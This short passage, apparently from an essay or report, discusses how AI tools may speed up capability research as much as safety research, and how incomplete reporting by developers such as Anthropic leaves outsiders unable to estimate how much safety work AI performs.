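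The same tools also speed up research on making AI more capable. If AI makes both kinds of research five times as productive and the developer keeps safety at 6% of its research computing, safety research grows fivefold, but so does the research that may create new dangers. If AI is better at writing code and improving test scores than at judging whether a model is trustworthy, safety could fall behind even if its share of spending stays the same.

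The accounts are still incomplete. For one week in July 2026, Anthropic reported the share of research computing used for safety and the share used for research that AI systems did themselves, but not how much of the safety work AI did. Outsiders can't convert spending into a reasonable estimate of effort until developers report that overlap and how often people find serious mistakes in the AI's safety research.
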